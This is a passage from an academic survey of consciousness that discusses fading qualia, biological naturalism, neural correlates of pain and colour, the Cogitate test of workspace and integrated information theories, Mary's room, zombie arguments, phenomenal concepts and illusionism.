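A second argument concerns whether those experiences would be the same as the original person's. Suppose surgeons install a silicon copy of one of the person's visual circuits beside the original, with a switch between the two, and an apple looks red when the neurons are in use and blue when the silicon is. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the apple change colour for the person, but they would never notice, because their functional organisation would stay the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe. If he is right, people with the same functional organisation cannot have inverted colour experiences in our world, even though we can imagine it.

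The objection to step 6 is that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' thinking is impaired, whereas Joe's is working properly. But we count Joe as reasonable because of how he functions. Someone who denies that functioning is enough for experience may also deny that it is enough for real judgement. Joe's judgements would then fade along with his experience of colour, and he would have no false beliefs about what he sees. Pylyshyn thought it absurd for someone to go on talking sensibly while ceasing to mean anything, but those who agree with Searle can accept it.

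Lerchner rejects step 2, because a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical signals leaves out its metabolism and chemistry, just as a mechanical heart pumps blood but does not release the hormones that a living heart does. In his view, it is no mystery that experience fades as neurons are replaced, because the surgeons are removing what produces it. This doesn't explain what Joe's experience is like when half his neurons are gone. His better objection is that if a neuron's chemical effects on its neighbours are part of the organisation, the chips have to reproduce those effects too, and perhaps only living cells can. Chalmers does not need anyone to be able to perform the surgery, but he is arguing about the laws of our world, so he could not rely on a chip that those laws made impossible.

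*Minds and Material Composition* describes the reverse experiment, which keeps the neurons but stops them from affecting one another. A controller signals each neuron to fire when it should. The neurons fire in the pattern of a normal brain, but none makes another fire, just as the bulbs in a theatre sign don't light one another. If we doubt that these neurons would feel pain, we must think that the right material firing in the right pattern is not enough. This supports the functionalists' emphasis on causal relations, but it doesn't show that a different material would work as well.

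Even if the fading qualia argument succeeds in showing that a silicon copy of a person would have experiences, such as the pain of a toothache, it does not explain why those experiences occur. It supports its conclusion by making the alternatives look implausible, and Chalmers himself attributes the link between organisation and experience to a psychophysical law.

### The case for living matter

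Searle's biological naturalism holds that consciousness is a biological phenomenon that depends on the causal powers of living brains. Yet in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he allowed that a thinking machine might be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. Chemistry could still make some materials unsuitable. Campero and colleagues note that a silicon copy of a human living in our atmosphere would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is sand. Carbon may therefore matter because it is good for building living things, not because its atoms have some special connection with experience.

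The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the strongest current case for this view in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), a target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He argues first that brains are less like computers than people assume. We can copy a program from one computer to another, but a brain's activity continually alters the cells and connections that produce it, so it is not clear what we would copy. An algorithm specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take, whereas brain processes happen in continuous time. Many people accept computational functionalism because they already think of the brain as a computer, so these differences weaken the case for it, though they do not refute it.

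Seth then proposes a specific role for living matter. The brain constantly predicts the signals it receives, including signals from inside the body about heartbeat and blood chemistry, and uses these predictions to keep the body within the limits it can survive. Seth believes that emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive come from this regulation. Even single cells need it, because they must keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive, so he sees no obvious level below which the biology stops mattering. He thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current course, but that conscious AI would be more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things.

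Kanai and Ma reply that anyone who thinks the material matters should say what it contributes. If another material could make the same contribution, living tissue isn't necessary. The demand is reasonable, but meeting it would not always help the computational functionalist. If living tissue contributes by breaking down sugar, for example, a different chemical system might do the same, but a program could not do so just by running.

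Seth's account could explain a good deal about what feelings are like. Fear, for example, prepares the body to escape, so it makes sense that it involves a pounding heart and feels urgent. But the brainstem also adjusts our blood pressure from moment to moment, and we normally feel nothing. If regulating the body can happen with or without experience, Seth's account would replace the question of why firing neurons should feel like anything with the question of why some bodily regulation does.

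In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block distinguishes the computational role of a mental state from the biological "meat" that fills that role in us. According to Ma and Kanai, he argues that we cannot learn from introspection alone which of the two is crucial for consciousness. We can't easily find out by studying people either, because everyone we could study has both. The meat might matter, for example, because of how neurons communicate. At most synapses in the human brain, an electrical signal causes the release of a chemical, which produces an electrical change in the next cell. A computer could calculate the results without any such chemical.

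What we conclude about pain in insects and computers depends heavily on whether chemistry or computational organisation matters. An insect has neurons that use many of the same chemicals as ours, but it may lack much of the organisation that some theories require. A computer might one day have that organisation without any of the chemistry. If the chemistry is crucial, we should be readier to believe that the insect feels pain than that such a computer does, and the reverse is true if the organisation is crucial.

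Block is right that it is still an open question whether a mind needs biological material, but showing that it does would not close the explanatory gap Levine identified. Knowing that pain requires chemical signals between neurons would help us decide which animals feel it, but would not explain why those signals hurt.

Bishop and Nasuto argue that consciousness seems to require states that matter to the system itself. They think metabolism can supply such states, because a living thing has to take in energy and keep rebuilding itself, or it dies. Sugar is therefore good for a bacterium, whether or not anyone describes it that way. Nothing is good or bad for a calculator, and they argue that a computer's states matter only to the people who use it. Lerchner's mapmaker is a living organism that must maintain itself, and Bekkers and Ciaunica also restrict consciousness to self-maintaining systems.

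This is a plausible account of how something could matter before anyone was there to interpret it. It might also help explain how an organism's states come to be about things like food. But yeast and liver cells have a metabolism too, and few people think they feel anything. A patient's brain cells stay alive under general anaesthesia, though they use less energy, and the patient feels no pain. Metabolism alone is therefore not enough for experience. A defender could say that metabolism produces experience only when a brain is organised and active in the right way, but would then need to explain why metabolism is necessary too.

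Lerchner does not rule out artificial consciousness, and neither do Bishop and Nasuto. A machine that gathered its own energy and continually rebuilt its parts might meet their conditions, and damage would then be bad for it as it is for a bacterium. We would still have to ask whether the damage caused it pain or only made it more likely to break down.

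## What brain science explains about experience so far

Neuroscientists study experience mainly by comparing people's reports with their brain activity, because most people can tell us what they feel. We can't ask a bacterium whether damage hurts, and we wouldn't know whether to believe a machine's answer. The aim of these comparisons is to find the neural correlates of experience. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the smallest set of brain mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for an experience. It distinguishes them from enabling factors, such as a beating heart, which are necessary for experience but don't determine what a person experiences.

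One way to find neural correlates of experience is to show a face to one eye and a house to the other. Most people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although neither picture changes. In 1998 Frank Tong and his colleagues found that activity in a face-responsive brain region rose when volunteers reported seeing the face and fell when they reported seeing the house.

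This result shows which brain activity accompanies the experience of seeing a face, but doesn't explain why it does. Physicalists who think the activity is the experience would expect the same brain scans as people who think a psychophysical law links the two.

### What C-fibres do

C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry signals from the skin and other organs to the spinal cord. Pain can't simply be the firing of these fibres, because some of them signal itch or warmth, and they can fire while a patient under general anaesthetic feels nothing. People who have lost a hand can also feel pain in it, even though its C-fibres are gone.

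Philosophers use "C-fibre firing" as a stand-in for the real mechanism of pain. In *Closing the Gap on Pain*, Polger and Sufka (2004) think that the real mechanism, examined in detail, fits the feeling of pain much better than Levine suggests.

When people stub a toe, they usually feel a sharp, well-located pain followed by a dull, spreading one. Aδ nerve fibres, which have a fatty sheath, carry the signals for the sharp pain at roughly 5 to 30 metres per second, while C-fibres, which have no sheath, carry those for the dull pain at about one metre per second. A toe is about a metre from the spinal cord, so the Aδ signals arrive within a fifth of a second and the C-fibre signals about a second after the injury.

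Other features of pain match features of the nervous system. Separate receptors respond to pressure, heat and chemicals, which helps to explain why a crushed finger and a burn feel different. One receptor responds to both heat and capsaicin, the active ingredient in chillies, which is why chillies seem to burn. Activity in the nerve fibres broadly follows how strong people say a pain is. Their ratings rise in proportion to the stimulus raised to a power between 3 and 3.5, so doubling the stimulus multiplies the rating by 8 to 11. People can tell where a pain is because neighbouring parts of the skin send signals to neighbouring parts of a map of the body in the somatosensory cortex, a strip across the top of the brain.

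Researchers have separated how strong a pain is from how unpleasant it is. In a 1997 study, volunteers held their hands in hot water while hypnotic suggestions changed how much the pain bothered them but not how intense it seemed. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, changed with the unpleasantness. When the same group used hypnosis to change the intensity instead, activity changed most in the somatosensory cortex. A 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged that region on one side could not describe or locate a painful laser pulse on his left hand. He reported only a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, which he wanted to avoid.

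### Does the science of pain close the gap?

Polger and Sufka use these details to argue that pain and the mechanism are the same thing. They assume that two things are identical if they have the same identity conditions, meaning the same requirements for being that thing. The more closely the structure of pain matches the structure of the mechanism, the better our evidence that the two share these conditions. A single match would prove little, so they also rely on background theories. Someone who accepts modern chemistry can wonder which molecule water consists of, but it would be odd for them to wonder whether water is made of molecules at all. Polger and Sufka think a mature neuroscience will make it just as odd to wonder whether pain is a brain process.

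They admit that no such general theory exists yet, but reply that biologists have no complete account of life either, and few people now see an explanatory gap there. They also set aside Chalmers and Jackson's demand that one be able to derive the identity by reasoning.

Some pains come in two waves because the nerve fibres that carry them conduct signals at different speeds. This makes the link between pain and the nervous system look less arbitrary, since we would be surprised if such fibres produced one long, even ache. But the speeds explain only the order of the waves, not why the early signals feel sharp and the later ones dull, or why either hurts.

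The proposed match between unpleasantness and the anterior cingulate cortex is also less secure than it looked in 2004. In 2016 Tim Salomons and his colleagues scanned two people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. Stimuli that would hurt most people activated much the same brain regions, including the anterior cingulate, in these two as in four people with normal pain. Activity there can therefore occur without unpleasantness. Polger and Sufka could reply that neuroscientists need to find a more specific pattern of activity, and they may well be right.

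Even if we found a better pattern of firing neurons, nobody could work out from it that something must feel unpleasant, which is the difference from water that Robinson pointed out. We know the pattern and the feeling go together only because people tell us. A believer in psychophysical laws would also expect the structure of pain to match the structure of its mechanism, so the match is no more evidence that pain is identical to its mechanism than that a law connects them. The case for identity has to come from simplicity, as Block and Stalnaker said.

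### The global workspace and integrated information

Theories of consciousness are attempts to explain what the correlates of different experiences have in common. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) observe that most processing, in brains and machines, is unconscious. We recognise faces, parse sentences and keep our balance without being aware of how we do it. But at any moment, a small amount of information becomes available for almost any purpose. We can talk about it, remember it and combine it with other thoughts. According to their global neuronal workspace theory, this happens when a network of neurons with long connections, many of them in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, broadcasts the information to the rest of the brain.

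The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene expects the broadcast to start suddenly. In *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a 2026 lecture at the Collège de France, he compares this sudden start to a phase transition and calls it "ignition". An experiment with two targets in a rapid series of images supports this view. People often miss the second target, but they tend to see it either clearly or not at all, with few reports in between.

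This is a functional theory, since anything that broadcast information in the right way would have a workspace. It explains how some information, but not all, comes to guide speech and action. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) points out that a theory of when information becomes available does not directly address why it is felt. A defender of the workspace can reply that being felt is nothing more than being available, but this repeats the functionalist claim, which the brain recordings do not establish.

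Tononi's integrated information theory, by contrast, starts with features that he thinks every experience has, such as being unified and being one specific experience among many. He argues that a physical system can have these features only if its parts affect one another so much that any division of the system would lose some of its causal structure. The amount that would be lost is the system's integrated information, written Φ.

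A much simpler version of Φ than Tononi's current one shows the idea. Suppose a system has two units, each of which is on or off. In one design, each unit copies the other's last state. In another, each unit keeps its own state. In both, the present state completely determines the next one, which amounts to 2 bits of information. If we replace any signals between the units with random ones, the next state of the first design becomes random and we lose both bits. In the second design, we lose nothing. By this measure, Φ is 2 bits for the first system and zero for the second, which is just two separate units.

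Φ depends on the physical connections, not on the program a machine runs. A computer could therefore simulate a conscious brain and have very little Φ itself. Many people find some of the theory's consequences hard to believe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large but simple grid of logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

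### The Cogitate test

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a crate of wine that science would locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus reports that Chalmers won. Koch conceded in June 2023, when the Cogitate Consortium presented a direct test of two theories of consciousness.

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues report the results of an experiment that supporters of both theories helped to design. The supporters agreed beforehand which results would count against their theories, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. Of the 256 participants, 120 had their brains scanned by functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 by magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were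 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

Participants saw pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. Some of the pictures faced forwards and others were turned to the side. The task was to spot occasional targets, such as one particular face. In every block, half of the pictures came from categories that were irrelevant to the task, which helped the researchers separate seeing a picture from acting on it.

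The workspace theory implies that whatever a person consciously sees should leave a trace in the prefrontal cortex. The patients' prefrontal electrodes did carry information about categories. A computer program could use them to tell faces from objects about 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It was right more than 95 per cent of the time when it used electrodes towards the back of the brain. But the prefrontal electrodes gave no information about which way a face was turned, although the patients could see this clearly.

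Dehaene's side had also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, because the person's experience changes both times. The researchers found the first burst but not the second. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although some electrodes in visual areas did.

Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain, and its supporters predicted that activity there would last for as long as a person saw a picture. Of 657 electrodes in that region, 25 recorded such activity, which was enough for the prediction to pass. The supporters also predicted that areas specialised for faces or objects would stay synchronised with early visual areas for the whole of that time. The researchers found only brief synchrony, and they regard this as the most serious result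 against the theory.

Supporters of the workspace theory replied that the experiment had confirmed the burst at the start, even for pictures that did not matter to the task. They added that every picture was clearly visible, so the study could not test their central claim, about the difference between seeing something and missing it. This is a fair account of the experiment's limits, but it doesn't explain the missing second burst, which they had agreed in advance would count against them.

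Tononi's side attributed the missing synchrony to poor coverage. The electrode counts support this explanation, since only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Gibbons and colleagues plan a related test in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from individual neurons.

Critics outside the project were harsher. The New York Times (2025) reported that 124 experts had signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and objecting that the experiment did not test the theory's basic claims. The psychologist Joel Snyder said that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Ferrante and colleagues accept part of this criticism, because they tested each theory's claim about where in the brain consciousness arises, and a theorist could change that claim and keep the rest of the theory. Block has also noted that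 people have cited the same finding, that what someone sees can be read from activity in their prefrontal cortex, both for and against theories like Dehaene's.

Even if all the predicted bursts had appeared, we would know when information becomes widely available in the brain, but could still ask why that feels like anything. Tononi answers this differently, by identifying an experience with a structure of causes and effects. If he is right, nothing could have the structure without the experience. But he reaches this conclusion by assuming that every feature of experience must correspond to a feature of some physical structure. Someone who doubts that two units copying each other could feel anything will want a reason to accept that assumption.

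### Matching the structure of colour

The best reason to accept a theory of consciousness would be that it predicts what particular experiences are like. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of one such prediction. Integrated information theory implies that differences in how neurons are connected should distort how space looks, even where the neurons are inactive. The researchers will look for this distortion around the blind spot, the small part of each eye's visual field that falls on a patch of retina with no receptors.

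Scientists have made more progress with colour. Orange looks more like red than like green, and people can rate such similarities for many pairs of colours. We can use these ratings to draw a map on which similar colours are close together. The main hues form a rough circle, running from red through yellow, green and blue back to red.

In 2009, Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger looked for the same arrangement in the brain. They scanned people's brains while showing them eight colours, and measured how similar the patterns of activity were. In V4 and a neighbouring visual area, similar colours produced similar patterns, and the patterns followed the order of the hues. The patterns in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, did not have this arrangement, even though a computer could identify the colour more accurately from V1 than from anywhere else. So a region can contain a lot of information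 about colour without having the structure of colour experience. Whether a region has that structure is a better clue to what colour experience depends on than how accurately a computer can identify colours from its activity.

Such maps also help test the inverted spectrum argument. If the colors formed a perfectly regular circle, rotating it by half a turn would leave all the distances between them unchanged, so two people could agree on how similar any two colors are and still have opposite experiences of them.

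Real colour space is less regular. People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, and a full inversion would swap those two ranges. Someone with inverted experiences who was otherwise like us would therefore make unusual colour judgements. Colours also differ in how they change when darkened. Dark blue still looks blue, but dark orange looks brown, which many people consider a different colour.

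Genji Kawakita and his colleagues used irregularities of this kind in a 2025 study. They collected similarity ratings for 93 colours, which form 4,278 pairs, and pooled the ratings into groups. A computer program matched one group's map to another's using only the distances between points, with no colour labels. For people with typical colour vision, the best match paired red with red and blue with blue. The maps of colour-blind people did not match theirs in this way.

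These results make a hidden inversion among ordinary people less likely. They don't rule it out, because two people's experiences of colour could differ even if all the similarities between colours were the same for both. Someone might see colours that none of us has ever seen, arranged in the same irregular pattern.

Similar judgements also don't guarantee that there is any experience. The same group asked the language model GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the 93 colours and found that its map closely matched that of people with typical colour vision. The model could have learned those similarities from human writing, so few people would conclude that it sees colours. A match with V4 activity is better evidence than a match between ratings, because it concerns the process that produces the ratings. But the structure of that activity can explain why orange looks more like red than like green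 only if we assume that the subject sees colours.

### Seth's real problem

Seth thinks scientists should begin by making that assumption. In a 2016 essay and his book *Being You* (2021), he proposed that they work on what he calls the real problem of consciousness, which is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience in terms of processes in the brain and body, rather than starting with why there is any experience. Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, use the term "mapping problem" for the question of which kinds of organisation go with which experiences.

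Scientists have made some progress on each of Seth's aims. For explanation, they can say why pain comes in two waves. For prediction, they can send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex its electrical response is. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and her colleagues set a threshold using people known to be conscious or unconscious. With it, they correctly identified 36 of 38 patients who showed minimal signs of consciousness. For control, the neurologist Josef Parvizi passed a current in 2012 through electrodes over areas of a patient's brain that respond to faces. The patient said Parvizi's face had turned into somebody else's.

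If this programme succeeded completely, scientists could tell from a brain scan exactly how a toothache feels, including how sharp, widespread and unpleasant it is, and could change any of these at will. Chalmers would accept all of this and say that they had discovered the psychophysical laws. But he would add that someone who knew only the physics could not have worked out that the patient felt anything.

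Seth hopes that the hard problem will seem less pressing as this work continues, and may eventually disappear, as the mystery of life did. Polger and Sufka would say that the scientists had found out what a toothache is, and Dennett would say that there were no further facts about it to find. But they could all make the same predictions about the next patient, so no experiment of this kind would show which of them was right.

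## What the gap shows about the world or about us

Chalmers and Dennett could accept the same brain science and still disagree about what the explanatory gap means. Chalmers thinks it reflects a real division in nature. Many physicalists trace it to the concepts we use for our own experiences, while McGinn traces it to the limits of human intelligence. Dennett thinks we only need to explain why people believe there is a gap.

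### Mary leaves the black-and-white room

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes, including how light affects the eye and what makes people say "red". Then she leaves the room and sees a tomato for herself. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. His argument has two premises:

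- Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
- When she sees the tomato, she learns a new fact about colour vision.

It follows that some facts about colour vision are not physical. Jackson counted facts about causes and effects as physical, so Mary would also know the complete machine table for human vision. If the argument works, it refutes functionalism as well as the identity theory.

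The American philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis rejected the second premise. They thought Mary gains abilities, not knowledge of a fact. She can now recognise red things by looking and imagine red at will, much as learning to ride a bicycle gives someone an ability that no book could. Jackson replied in 1986 that Mary might later doubt whether other people have experiences like hers. She would then be wondering about a fact, since she would have no doubts about her own abilities.

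In Dennett's alternative ending, Mary's captors show her a blue banana, and she tells them at once that it is the wrong colour. She knows exactly how blue and yellow things affect her nervous system, so she can tell from her own reactions which colour she is seeing. Dennett thinks Jackson's version convinces us because we imagine someone who knows a great deal rather than everything physical. He may be right, but Jackson needs only the claim that Mary didn't know beforehand what blue looks like, and that could be true even if she can identify blue from her reactions.

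By the late 1990s Jackson had given up the knowledge argument. In 1982 he had accepted that the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects. This meant that the way the tomato looks to Mary can't be what makes her gasp, which he came to find unbelievable. He decided that seeing red puts Mary into a new state that represents the tomato in a certain way, and that the physical facts are enough for such a state. Papineau complains that Jackson has "kept the bad bit of the knowledge argument, and thrown away the good bit". To keep the demand that physics entail everything, Jackson had to deny that Mary's new concept of red is independent of what she knew before. Papineau would rather accept that the concept is independent and drop the demand.

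### From conceiving of zombies to their possibility

A zombie, the imagined physical duplicate of a person without experience, would pull its hand away from a hot pan and complain of toothache, and, as DeBrota and List note, its brain scans would look the same as ours. Chalmers thinks that the laws of our world rule zombies out but that they are possible in a broader sense, and he argues from this against physicalism:

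1. We can conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but contains no experience.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts alone do not guarantee that anyone has experiences.
4. If physicalism is true, the physical facts do guarantee this.
5. So physicalism is false.

To conceive of zombies in Chalmers's sense, we must both imagine a coherent situation and judge that, if it were real, there would be people physically just like us who felt nothing, as Fischer and Sytsma explain in *Zombie Intuitions* (2021). Dennett suspects that nobody has done this properly, and that people who say they have are imagining something less than a perfect duplicate. Chalmers answers that anyone who sees a contradiction in the idea should be able to say where it is.

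The second premise is the most disputed. We seem able to conceive of water that isn't H₂O, but if water is H₂O, that is impossible. Chalmers replies, much as Kripke did about heat, that we are conceiving of something possible, a different liquid that looks and behaves like water, and wrongly calling it water. We can't correct the description of a zombie in the same way, because no creature can be in pain without feeling it.

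A physicalist can still hold that zombies are impossible, even though no amount of reasoning would reveal it. Chalmers objects that we know of no other impossibility of this kind. In 2007 the British philosopher Keith Frankish described "anti-zombies", purely physical duplicates of us that are conscious. If we can conceive of them, then by Chalmers's own reasoning they are possible, and physical facts can be enough for experience. Zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible, so either conceiving is a poor guide to what is possible or we can't conceive of one of the two. Chalmers could say that it is easy to picture conscious people in a physical world but much harder to conceive of the physical facts making them conscious. The argument then depends on comparing two things that people find hard to imagine clearly.

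If Chalmers's argument works, the comparison with a gland is right about one thing, that the mind is distinct from the brain activity that produces it. But the mind would not be a substance, and a law of nature would be needed to connect it to that activity. The comparison with wetness would fail, because a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a lake could not be dry, whereas such a duplicate of a person could lack experience. Experience would have to be strongly emergent, as Broad believed. Running a program might still produce experience, but experience would not consist in running it.

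### A new concept for an old fact

Physicalists who agree that Mary learns something can say that she learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that Cicero was a great orator and then hears the same about Tully, which is another name for Cicero.

The American philosopher Brian Loar developed this idea in 1990. He compared phenomenal concepts, the concepts of experiences that we form by having them, with the concept a visitor to the California desert might form of an unfamiliar plant. After seeing a few, the visitor can recognise "another one of those" without knowing anything about the species. If a botanist gave a full description of the same plant, the visitor could not tell just by thinking about it that it described the plant they had seen. In Loar's view, Mary forms a concept of this kind when she sees the tomato, and it refers to a brain state she had already studied.

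A weakness of the comparison is that the visitor recognises the plant by its appearance, which is distinct from the plant. If Mary recognised her brain state by a felt appearance, that appearance would also need explaining. Loar answered that phenomenal concepts refer to experiences directly, without a separate appearance in between.

According to Papineau, we can think about pain by having a pain or imagining one, so the thought itself contains something like pain. Thoughts about neurons don't contain that feeling. He suggests that people notice this difference and conclude that descriptions of neurons leave the pain out. He calls this inference the antipathetic fallacy, and it is a mistake because a description can refer to a feeling without producing it.

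In his own version of Mary's story, someone shows her a coloured piece of paper without telling her what colour it is. She can now think about "that kind of experience", but she can't learn what usually causes such experiences or what effects they have just by reflecting on the concept. Dennett's Mary might work it out, but only by observing her own reactions. This is good evidence that phenomenal concepts are independent of functional ones.

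It is less clear that a simple confusion could be so persistent, because philosophers who have learned about the antipathetic fallacy still find the link between pain and neurons puzzling. Papineau suspects that most physicalists, including himself, don't fully believe their own view, and compares them with airline passengers who cross their fingers at take-off. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk objected that people have no reason to think that every concept of pain must involve pain. Papineau replied that people are muddled, not reasoning from evidence. He accepts that this is a psychological claim and may be true of only some people.

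In 2007 Chalmers presented a dilemma for every account of this kind. Suppose a feature of our concepts, C, explains why we find a gap. We can ask whether zombies would have C.

- If we can conceive of zombies without C, physical facts don't explain C, and there is now a gap between physics and our concepts.
- If zombies must have C, it can't explain our situation. Mary finds out what it is like to see red, but her zombie twin would have C and find out nothing of the kind.

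The philosopher Katalin Balog replied in 2012 that physicalists can accept the first possibility. If we describe C in terms of experience, for example by saying that some thoughts contain pains, then we can conceive of zombies without it. But this is the original gap again, and physicalists can explain it in the same way as before. Balog thought that neither side could force the other to concede, which seems right, and she didn't claim to have refuted Chalmers. Her reply shows that a physicalist can consistently accept the gap, but it doesn't explain why C-fibre firing hurts.

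If the gap comes from our concepts, pain may be related to neurons as wetness is to water molecules, even though we can deduce only the wetness from the parts. The impression that the brain gives off a separate product would then come from a confusion. But phenomenal concepts would not help us decide whether experience is chemical or computational. Mary could think about "that kind of experience" for years without discovering whether it was a chemical state or a step in a program.

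### McGinn on a link we cannot understand

According to Frankish's introductory textbook *Consciousness* (2005), McGinn compares the appearance of consciousness in the universe to the Big Bang. In a 1989 paper, he argued that human beings will never understand how brains produce consciousness.

McGinn began with other animals. A monkey can't form the concept of an electron, and he saw no reason to think that human minds are the first with no such limits. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, because otherwise consciousness would be a miracle. He then considered how we might discover this property:

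1. We could look inward. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but not with the way they depend on the brain.
2. We could look at the brain. Our senses present things as having shapes, sizes and positions in space, and however closely we look, we find more properties of this kind.
3. We could infer something we can't observe, as physicists inferred electrons. But McGinn thought that we form such concepts by extending what we observe, and that we never need to mention experience to explain what we observe in the brain.

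He concluded that the property is closed to us. In arguing for this, he tried to explain why we can't see how brain activity could produce experience, an explanation that du Bois-Reymond's similar verdict lacked.

The third step is the weakest. Scientists can try to explain not only observations of the brain but also why certain brain activity goes with certain experiences, and a theory of that would have to mention both the activity and the experiences. Physicists have also formed concepts, such as that of a quantum state, that differ greatly from anything we see or touch. McGinn could answer that these concepts still help us explain only physical events. But if physics has already taken us so far from ordinary observation, it is hard to be confident about where our ability to form concepts ends.

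Dennett also objected that monkeys are not puzzled by electrons because they can't understand the question, whereas we understand the question about consciousness very well. This gives us some reason to hope we can answer it, but not much, because people can understand a question they will never be able to answer.

McGinn's view implies that experience emerges from the brain in a way that a more intelligent creature would find no more mysterious than wetness, but that would always look like strong emergence to us. Since we could never explain how brains produce experience, we couldn't use such an explanation to find out whether experience depends on the brain's chemistry or on its computations. Searle's supporters and the functionalists could still argue about machines, but only on other grounds.

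### Explaining why people believe in the gap

In *The Conscious Mind* Chalmers accepted that human behaviour has a complete physical explanation. Writing a book is behaviour, so Chalmers's zombie twin would write the same book, including the claim that we are surer of our experience than of anything else, even though the zombie would have no experience. Chalmers called this the paradox of phenomenal judgment but did not think it refuted his view.

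In 2018 David Chalmers proposed that philosophers and scientists work on the "meta-problem" of consciousness, the problem of explaining why we think consciousness poses a hard problem, without assuming that anyone has experiences. A successful explanation may lead us to ask why we should believe in felt qualities at all. If we would believe in them whether or not they existed, our belief is poor evidence that they do.

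Dennett had already given his answer in *Qualia Disqualified*, a chapter of his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*. He denied that experiences have special felt qualities but agreed "wholeheartedly" that they seem to. He imagined a robot that compares the red of Santa Claus's suit with the red of the American flag. It has stored the flag's colour as number 163, and its camera registers the suit as 172. The difference is 9, so it concludes that the suit is a somewhat deeper red. It needs nothing red inside it to do this. Dennett thinks the same kind of thing happens in us when we compare the two colours from memory, and that the only important difference is that we have far more associations with red.

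Searle thought this absurd, and the two argued about it in The New York Review of Books in 1995. In his review of Dennett's book, Searle had asked readers to pinch their left forearms and notice the pain. Dennett wrote back that consciousness would remain a mystery until someone found an obvious but false intuition about it. His candidate was the belief that we know what we are talking about when we talk about "that feeling". Searle replied that we can be wrong about where a pain is but not about whether we are conscious. If it consciously seems to him that he is conscious, he argued, he is, because in this case the appearance is the reality.

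Illusionists reply that "seems" can have two meanings. Frankish, who gave illusionism its best-known defence in 2016, holds that a pain seems to have a special felt quality when the brain represents it as having one. Such a representation can be false, and the brain can produce it without any further feeling. He compares the hard problem with a magic trick, where we need to explain why the audience thinks a magician sawed a person in half and put them back together, not how the magician did it. Frankish accepts that people are in pain, if this means they are in a state that grips their attention and that they badly want to end, but he denies that the state has the extra quality Jackson thought Mary had missed.

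Chalmers wrote in 1996 that he had little idea what it could mean to call consciousness an illusion. When a straight stick looks bent in water, someone has an experience of a bent stick. Illusionists have to describe an illusion that doesn't involve experience in this sense. Frankish's account of representation shows that they can do so without contradicting themselves. But they also have to explain which brain processes produce the illusion and why it is so hard to dispel, and so far they have offered only sketches. Even a complete account would not settle the matter, because Chalmers could accept every detail and still say that the same processes come with real experience, and that we know this experience directly, not by inference. However, his zombie twin, a physical duplicate without experience, would say the same thing.

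Illusionism suits the computational account best. If it is true, a program that explained why people judge that a toothache has an indescribable awfulness would leave nothing else to explain. A machine that made the same judgements for the same reasons would lack nothing we have. The excretion account would have no product for the brain to give off, and the emergence account would have only abilities and beliefs to explain, which could follow from facts about neurons as wetness follows from facts about molecules.

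### Do most people see a gap?

Fischer and Sytsma suspected that the word "zombie" affects people's judgements, because the zombies in films are dead inside. They advertised a free personality test to recruit native English speakers from North America with little or no training in philosophy. After they excluded people who had not read the story carefully enough, 247 of 638 remained.

These participants imagined scientists copying a person molecule by molecule. The copy has the same kind of brain and behaves the same way, but "all is dark inside". One group read about a "zombie" and the other about a "duplicate". The table shows the percentage who disagreed with each statement, among the 188 people who clearly accepted that the copy had the same brain and behaviour.

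```
statement about the copy                  "zombie"    "duplicate"
It could have conscious experiences.        32.3          20.0
It would have feelings and emotions.        39.8          20.0
It would be sentient.                       31.2          15.8
It would feel like something to be it.      31.2          22.1
```

The last difference may be due to chance, and the first is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Even so, people were clearly more willing to deny that a "zombie" had an inner life. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word "zombie" accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies, and that most people without philosophical training cannot conceive of them.

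In a comment on the study, Frankish (2022) agreed that the effect of the label "zombie" weakens the evidence that zombies are conceivable. Chalmers (2022) was sceptical in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, pointing out that philosophers had used the same argument for years with labels such as "absent qualia" and "imitation man", and it had seemed no less effective.

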